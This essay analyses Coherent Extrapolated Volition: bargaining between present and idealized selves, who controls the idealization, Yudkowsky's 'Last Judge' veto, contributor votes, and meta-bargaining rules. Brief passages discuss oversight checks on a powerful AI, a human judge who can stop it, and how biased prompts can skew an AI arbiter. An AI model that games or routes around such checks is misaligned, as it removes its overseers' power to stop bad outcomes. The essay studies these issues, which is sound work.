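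Present people also don't all want to veto the same things. The Americans of 1800 included enslaved people, who had little reason to prefer their own century. If any American could have vetoed later changes, slaveholders could have kept slavery. So giving present people a veto may let some of them overrule others.

### Acting only where both selves agree

Under a rule proposed in a comment on Armstrong's post *CEV*, the AI would act only on wishes that a group holds now and would still hold after extrapolation, so neither the present nor the idealized self could authorize an action alone. The AI also could not alter a group's current or idealized mind unless the group wanted this both now and after extrapolation. This should stop the AI from pressuring people into values that are easier to satisfy.

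The rule protects people well against plans that are alien to them. Fred the hunter-gatherer doesn't know what a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to turn it into paperclips, and an idealized Fred couldn't authorize the AI to do so, however much his philosophy had improved. The rule also stops the AI from helping Fred murder Steve, because Fred's idealized self rejects that plan.

If the AI may intervene only on wishes that present people share with their idealized selves, how much it can do depends on how it describes those wishes. Present Fred and idealized Fred disagree about the boxes, but both want the diamond, so the AI can give Fred box B if it goes by his purpose instead of his words. The comment says to interpret people's current thoughts as those people currently wish, which helps if Fred would accept that reading. It doesn't help with real moral change. If present people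 see nothing wrong with a practice that their idealized selves would regard as a crime, the AI can refuse to assist with it but can't intervene, because there is no shared wish to act on.

Whether the extra check is worthwhile depends on how often present people and their idealized selves are wrong. Suppose an AI considers 100 possible actions, 50 good and 50 bad. The idealized selves it extrapolates approve 95% of the good actions and 5% of the bad ones, while present people approve 80% and 30%. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

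| Who has to approve | Good actions taken | Bad actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized selves only | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 38 | 0.75 |

The double check gives up 9.5 good actions to avoid 1.75 bad ones. That is worthwhile if a typical bad action does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as a good one does good, which is plausible when the action could be irreversible. But the errors of present people and of the extrapolation probably aren't independent, since extrapolation starts from the present mind and may keep its prejudices. If present people like every bad action that the extrapolation approves, the double check stops none of them.

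The double check also does not apply when people need to bargain. Under the proposal, if the wishes of two groups conflict, the AI follows moral rules determined by the extrapolated mind of the two groups combined. The commenter compares this to the veil of ignorance. The present ecologists and welfarists therefore get a say in what the AI does for each group separately, but only their idealized selves decide how to settle the dispute over wild animals. To extend the double check to the compromise, the AI would also need the present groups to accept the terms, and they could then hold out for more.

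### Whether idealized selves must keep early deals

In a bargain-first scheme, the idealized self may object that it never agreed to the deal. Doctors face a similar question when a patient with dementia has left earlier instructions for their care. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* discusses Dworkin's view that the earlier decision keeps its authority because it belongs to a single person whose life extends over time. The paper argues that if we accept McMahan's account of what connects a person to their future self, the patient is only weakly connected to the person who signed the instructions, so the instructions have less authority.

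The same reasoning applies to idealization. If decades of reflection leave only a weak connection between the present person and the idealized self, the present person's promises bind the idealized self less, and the idealized self has less right to make promises on the present person's behalf. Tobia's finding suggests a stronger connection. If we regard an improved self as the same person, we have more reason to let it speak for the original and to hold it to the original's obligations.

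A patient's instructions mainly concern the patient, whereas a bargain also involves someone who gave something in return. When Adam and Annie bet on moral realism, each accepted a risk because the other did. If Adam's idealized self could cancel the bet after learning that he had lost, Annie would have taken her risk in exchange for a worthless promise. The idealized Adam should therefore honor the bet, even though he knows more than the Adam who made it. He and Annie had already agreed on what to do if he lost, so learning that he lost doesn't reveal a mistake in the deal.

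The case for releasing the parties from a deal is stronger if reflection reveals something they hadn't considered. Suppose the ecologists and welfarists agreed on their 60% figure without considering that insects might feel nothing. Their idealized selves might both prefer new terms, in which case nobody has a reason to insist on the old ones. If only one side wants to reopen the deal, the other may have relied on it, and the AI has to weigh that reliance against the mistake, even if it could easily enforce the deal.

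Yudkowsky allows for some permanent commitments. He expects extrapolated humanity to write a bill of rights, which might bind every later system even if people change their minds, because its writers would rather give up the future than allow certain horrors. Later generations would then have to live under rules chosen by people who knew less than they did, which is the kind of veto by the past that he questioned in his example of America in 1800.

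Some early deals should stop being binding, however carefully the parties made them. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that people may one day see as crimes. If two present groups promised to respect each other's right to cage chimpanzees, and both came to see caging them as a terrible wrong, neither could reasonably hold the other to the promise. Even if only one group changed its mind, the other's consent wouldn't make the promise binding, because the chimpanzees never agreed to it.

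## Who controls the idealization

The way the AI has people reflect may affect whether they turn against caging chimpanzees. So if values are idealized before bargaining, whoever defines idealization can decide the outcome in advance.

Suppose an ecologist and an animal welfarist have 10 units of land to divide, and neither gets any without a deal. The ecologist would leave land wild, the welfarist would manage it to reduce suffering, and each now values every unit they control at 1. The designers could have them reflect for fifty years, either alone or together. If they reflect alone, both keep their views, and the Nash solution gives them 5 units each. If they reflect together, the welfarist persuades the ecologist that wilderness matters only as a refuge for species, and 2 units are enough for that. The ecologist then gains nothing from a third unit, so the Nash solution gives the ecologist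 2 units and the welfarist 8.

Both definitions are defensible. Yudkowsky wants people to grow up together because other people's influence can make them nicer. Baum answers that groups suffer from groupthink and favor their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. A third definition might begin with a year in the wilderness, after which the welfarist wants only 2 units and the ecologist gets 8. Anyone who could predict these results could choose the split by choosing the definition, without changing the bargaining rule. The present ecologist has as much reason to fight over the definition as over the land, even if the ecologist's idealized self would be happy with 2 units.

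The definition of reflection affects the outcome less here if present people bargain first. Suppose each takes 5 units and then reflects. An ecologist who comes to need only 2 can sell or give away the other 3, but nobody else can transfer them. The definition matters more again if the agreement is contingent, because it then determines which terms apply.

### Writing the first procedure

Yudkowsky's answer is to make the definition temporary by letting the initial dynamic rewrite itself. The programmers can test and adjust the dynamic for years before it works out what humanity would want in its place. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a legislature, a constitution, or something that isn't an AI of this kind. If the programmers had people reflect alone, and the idealized selves considered that a mistake, those selves could change it.

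Yudkowsky also wants to avoid giving people today a reason to fight over the first version of the scheme. He imagines someone called Dennis, who thinks he should own the world. Other people can't advise the programmers to give them the world instead, because Yudkowsky would delete their names from the advice before reading it. They have to suggest a general policy, and few would suggest listening to people like Dennis.

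Yudkowsky then imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to worry that they have made moral mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same system. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they look for advice that he and they could both accept. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the American to extrapolate what he would want if he were wiser, and to include everyone else in the extrapolation.

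This is a good argument for including everyone, but it leaves many details open. Yudkowsky supposes that the terrorists would want to extrapolate people to a medium distance, even over muddled opposition from those people's less extrapolated selves, because they would expect everyone to have accepted Islam by then. People who think they know the effect of the extrapolation distance therefore have a reason to fight over it, even though it seems like a technical setting. He points out that the first version will be specified through mathematical and programming choices, not in terms of political parties or who gets Alsace-Lorraine. But such choices can still affect who gets land. For example, the choice between reflecting alone and reflecting together moves 3 units from one person to the other.

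Whether rewriting removes the motive to fight depends on where the different starting points lead. If people who have reflected alone and people who have reflected together would all prefer joint reflection, the AI ends up with it wherever it starts, and the present ecologist can't save any land by fighting over the first version. But if people who have reflected alone distrust group pressure, while people who have reflected together think solitary reflection makes people narrow-minded, each method produces people who endorse it, and the programmers' first choice could be permanent.

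Yudkowsky accepts this possibility so long as the result is a nice place to live. He suggests the AI might survey the possible starting points and the procedures they lead to, and see whether one is obviously best, perhaps by extrapolating what humane philosophers would think of them. But the AI would have to do that survey with the procedure it already had.

A nice place to live should satisfy people who mainly want good lives for themselves. A commenter on the Arbital page similarly concedes that economic growth could make conflict unimportant to people who want happy, normal lives. But the commenter adds that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and satisfying any of those preferences takes resources. The ecologist might live very well in either future and still think that one has far too little wilderness.

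### What the designers have to decide

Baum names three decisions that designers can't leave to the AI: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the AI identifies those views) and aggregation (how it combines them).

The same Arbital commenter lists several rival answers about who should have standing. The AI could give equal weight to every living person, every creature it can extrapolate, or everyone who has ever lived. It could instead weight people by their present influence, or include future generations. The commenter doesn't think any of these is natural enough to end the argument. Arbital argues for living people, partly because they are a simple group that includes everyone who could now object or withdraw support. Dead people, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't object to being left out, and the living could later vote to include others.

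But some exclusions can prevent the people who would object from ever existing. Baum gives the example of posthumans, people transformed by technology into something beyond human. If only present humans have standing and they prefer to stay human, posthumans may never exist. If posthumans have standing from the start, the AI has to weigh their wish to exist against that preference.

Measuring people's values is difficult because people don't have a single consistent set. Someone may drive fast but say that people should drive slowly to protect the environment. An AI that watches this person will learn something different from one that asks. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. The discount rates it found ranged from −6%, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing. Idealization might resolve some of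 these contradictions, but the designers still have to decide how long people should reflect and what to do about any that remain.

Baum also doubts that reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar concluded through reasoning that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want humanity to die out before he developed his theory, and considers his conclusion worse than common sense. That judgment also depends on Baum's own values. A designer who stopped the extrapolation whenever it reached a conclusion like Benatar's would be choosing the result.

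Aggregation is also difficult when people hold values they refuse to trade off. One person might think nobody may ever pollute heavily, while another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. If the AI treats both views as infinitely strong, it can't weigh them against each other, but if it limits their strength, it misrepresents both people. Digital minds would make aggregation harder still, because if each copy of an AI had a vote, whoever could make the most copies could outvote everyone else.

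Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree with this argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They write that using people's preferences in place of an explicit moral theory only relocates the moral choices, and may hide them inside a learned model. This is a strong objection to the claim that a scheme is neutral, but a weaker one to the scheme itself. Seth Baum admits that designers who build in a moral theory face similar choices, such as whether to count the welfare of future generations.

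### The Last Judge

Since the designers may choose badly, a single volunteer could inspect the result and return one bit, "proceed" or "stop". Yudkowsky calls this person the Last Judge and would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded. In Arbital's version, the programmers learn nothing else after a "stop", and the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". If the programmers knew what the judge disliked, they might keep adjusting the procedure until they got a future that suited them.

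Yudkowsky would let the programmers refuse to run a procedure, because that leaves humanity no worse off than before, but he would not let them modify one that is running. After a refusal, they could try something else, such as extrapolating an idealized generic human or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He would allow them about three tries in total, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$. Searching through many procedures for one that suits the programmers would be gerrymandering.

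However, the number of bits doesn't measure how much is at stake. The three ways of idealizing the ecologist and the welfarist gave the ecologist 5, 2 or 8 units. An ecologist who could inspect each result and reject two could get 8 units within the three permitted attempts. The designers could reduce this danger by fixing the order of the attempts in advance and asking the judge to reject only disasters. But a judge who knew what came next might be tempted to call a tolerable result a disaster.

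A disaster may also be hard to recognize. If the AI let infants develop into something other than human adults, Yudkowsky's judge would have to decide whether to shut down the AI after seeing weeping parents and reading sophisticated philosophical arguments for the policy. Arbital warns that even looking inside the extrapolation could be dangerous, since a simulated future might contain things that manipulate the viewer.

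Yudkowsky isn't sure a Last Judge will be necessary. His general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do, so he would want evidence that the AI is much better than its programmers at checking whether such a system works sensibly. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a forum post, argues that appointing a judge doesn't make it less urgent to work out what the AI should aim at. According to the post, nobody has a reliable way to tell a good goal from one that would be far worse than extinction if the AI achieved it. A judge without such a method could still catch an obvious failure, such as a world of paperclips, but the designers would then need something better to try.

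### Letting the contributors vote

Arbital's other check replaces the judge with the idealized selves of the people who contributed to the project. It is meant for cases like the one in which 90% of idealized people want to own artificial people as slaves, and the contributors are still horrified after reflecting. The procedure has three stages, with a safe shutdown if they all fail:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as though nobody were going to check the result.
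2. It separately extrapolates the contributors, weighted by their contributions, and has them vote yes or no on everyone's extrapolated volition. They can't amend it. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out.
3. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down and the designers think again.

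In the first stage, the AI deletes any thought that an extrapolated person has about the coming check, so that the majority proposes what it actually wants. Suppose that most people would leave the contributors 1 unit out of 10, but the contributors would reject anything below 3. If the majority's idealized selves anticipated this, they would offer 3. The contributors would gain 2 units without ever using their veto, and a supposedly simple check would influence every detail of the plan. Arbital calls this a UDT influence, after updateless decision theory, in which agents choose the policy that works best given that others can predict it.

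Deleting them will lead the contributors to reject the offer of 1 unit, although both sides might have preferred the 3–7 split to the fallback. It also leaves the idealized selves less informed than CEV requires. They are supposed to know everything the AI knows, but here the AI hides a fact that would change what they asked for.

The contributors' hopes of getting something better from the fallback don't count either. If they rate everyone's volition at 5 and the fallback at 7, they should still vote yes unless 5 is too horrible to allow. But someone has to decide what counts as too horrible, and the contributors have much less power if the standard only covers worlds as bad as one with slavery than if it also covers a world with too few forests.

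The contributors can't write anything into the plan, but they can choose everyone's volition, a filtered version of it, or nothing. Their power also depends on how the designers measure contributions. Arbital mentions three possible measures: what people actually did, what they could rationally expect to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. A billionaire who gave $10 million might have far more weight than a programmer on the first measure but far less on the third.

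Arbital defends the filter as a kind of poetic justice. If Alice's idealized self would act against everyone else whenever it had the power, she can't consistently object when others leave that part of her out. This argument works against Alice, but the filter depends on what people would do with power they will never have, and many ordinary people might fail it. The contributors don't have to pass the filter before they vote, even though only they have a veto over everyone else.

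A simpler defense of the shutdown is that contributors needn't let others use the contributors' power against them, or run something they would regret building. That seems fair to the contributors, but if contributing earns someone a veto over humanity's future, governments and companies will want to become contributors and may fight over who counts as one.

### Shaping people before the extrapolation

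People who can't change the procedure might still change the values it starts from. Lying about their values won't help if the AI can read their minds, but really changing them might. In the land example, the ecologist loses 3 units because the welfarist's arguments succeed. An ecological movement that expected joint reflection could teach its members to distrust those arguments and to believe that no amount of wilderness is enough. If those lessons survived extrapolation, the ecologists would get 5 units instead of 2. The scheme would then reward parents, schools and movements for teaching people to resist persuasion and never be satisfied.

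Extrapolation would undo some of this. Members who learned that the movement had taught them these things to gain land might reject the lessons. But others might have had such a thorough upbringing that they would still approve of it after learning its purpose.

The AI could go further and work out what people would have valued if nobody had ever expected to be extrapolated, much as Arbital's procedure removes thoughts about the check. That would deal with lessons designed to influence the AI, but advertising, schooling and propaganda also shape people's values for reasons unrelated to the AI. The designers would have to decide which of these influences count as manipulation and how far back to trace them. If they tried to remove every influence, there might be no values left to extrapolate.

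Yudkowsky would like his own choices to affect the extrapolation, but not in a way he understood well enough to be tempted to manipulate his vote. Keeping people ignorant of how their values affect the result should make manipulation harder, but it would also make it harder for the ecologist to discover that the designers had picked a definition that favored the welfarist.

### Choosing the arbiter

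People who bet on a question that an AI model will judge can try to influence the model. In Adam and Annie's bet on moral realism, Adam pays Annie 4 units if it is true, and Annie pays Adam 6 if it is false. With a perfect judge, Adam expects to gain 1 unit and Annie expects to gain 3.

Suppose Adam gets the question worded so strictly that the model fails to recognize realism in a fifth of the cases where it is true. The model now decides in Annie's favor only 40% of the time. Adam's expected gain doubles to

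$$0.6 \times 6 - 0.4 \times 4 = 2,$$

while Annie's, with units worth three times as much to her if realism is true, falls to

$$\tfrac12(0.8 \times 12 - 0.2 \times 18) - \tfrac12 \times 6 = 0.$$

A biased prompt may look neutral because it only asks for a high standard of proof. Forethought hopes that people can agree on terms while they don't know the answer, but even without knowing whether realism is true, Adam can tell that a high standard of proof favors him. Forethought also suggests that AI models may have biases that are easier to audit than a human judge's, and a reputation for answering many similar questions fairly. Testing the prompt on other questions, including some where it would hurt Adam, might reveal the bias. The developer could be harder to check. If thousands of wagers relied on one model, a small change in its training could affect them all.

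Designers might also want AI assistants to help them decide how to idealize people. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* warns that it may be hard or impossible to build sufficiently helpful assistants without accidentally locking in a goal to some extent. For example, an assistant trained mainly on group discussions might recommend joint reflection because of that training.

### Bargaining over the bargaining rule

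The parties could bargain over these choices instead of leaving them to the designers. Economists have studied a simpler problem, called meta-bargaining, in which two people know what each outcome is worth to them but want to use different bargaining rules.

Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, but B has no use for more than 5. Nash's rule gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get, which means 6.67 for A and 3.33 for B. A therefore prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B prefers Nash's.

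Van Damme (1986) proposed a game in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* in which each person names a rule and demands what it would give them. Here A demands 6.67 and B demands 5, which together exceed what is available. The demands then become upper limits, and A and B apply their rules again to the outcomes that remain. A's maximum has dropped from 10 to 6.67, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives A only 5.71. Nash's rule still gives B 5, because removing options it wouldn't select doesn't change its result. In later rounds A's demand falls to 5.33, then 5.16, and approaches 5, so A gains nothing by naming the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead of Nash's. If both had named the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B would have done better by switching to Nash's.

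Van Damme considered bargaining rules that waste nothing, don't depend on the units of people's utilities, are the same for both parties, and never leave someone worse off because the other party is more risk-averse. Among these, only Nash's rule is an equilibrium in every bargain, meaning that if both people name it, neither can gain by naming another. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel 2002) obtains a similar result with a different game that allows every bargaining rule and any number of people.

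These results depend on the game, so they are a less neutral way to choose a rule than they seem. In van Damme's version, if A named Nash's rule and B named Kalai–Smorodinsky, they would demand 5 and 3.33, and 1.67 units would go to waste. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out this kind of inefficiency and modified the game without changing its conclusions. But *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes a different modified game in which only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every bargain, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) presents others that favor Kalai–Smorodinsky.

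A and B could also compromise between the rules. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) proposes repeatedly improving the disagreement point until nothing is wasted. In our example, A and B could each start by securing the smaller of the two amounts the rules offer them, 5 for A and 3.33 for B. Both rules would then split the remaining 1.67 units equally, for a final division of 5.83 and 4.17. A would prefer this procedure and B would prefer van Damme's game, so they would still have to bargain over which one to use.

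### Who bargains over the definition?

Bargaining over how to idealize people is harder because idealization changes how much they value the outcomes. A and B disagree about the rule, but they agree on what 5 units are worth to each of them. The ecologist's present and idealized selves disagree even about what the units are worth. The present ecologist sees joint reflection as a loss of 3 valuable units, but would consider those units worthless after going through it.

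If the parties use their present values to choose an idealization method, the scheme begins with a bargain between people who haven't reflected, even if it idealizes values before all later bargaining. If they use idealized values, someone must already have chosen a way to idealize them. They could bargain over that choice first, but this would raise the same question, and so on indefinitely.

Yudkowsky avoids an infinite regress by starting with present people and improving their judgment in stages. The parties might not need to agree on much at the first stage. For example, if the ecologist and the welfarist both want the AI to correct their mistakes about which animals can suffer, they could have it do only that, and let their better-informed selves choose between reflecting alone and reflecting together. This postpones the most contentious choice until people know more, although the better-informed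 ecologist may still predict which choice would mean losing land.

The first agreement also needs a disagreement point. If the talks fail, whoever builds the AI will probably choose the definition. Suppose the welfarists are certain to build it first and would choose joint reflection, which would give them 8 units. By present values, any definition that gave the ecologists more than 2 would give the welfarists less than 8, so the welfarists would have no reason to agree to it. But if failed talks would lead to a wasteful race that left each side expecting only 3 units, both would prefer to reflect alone and get 5 each.
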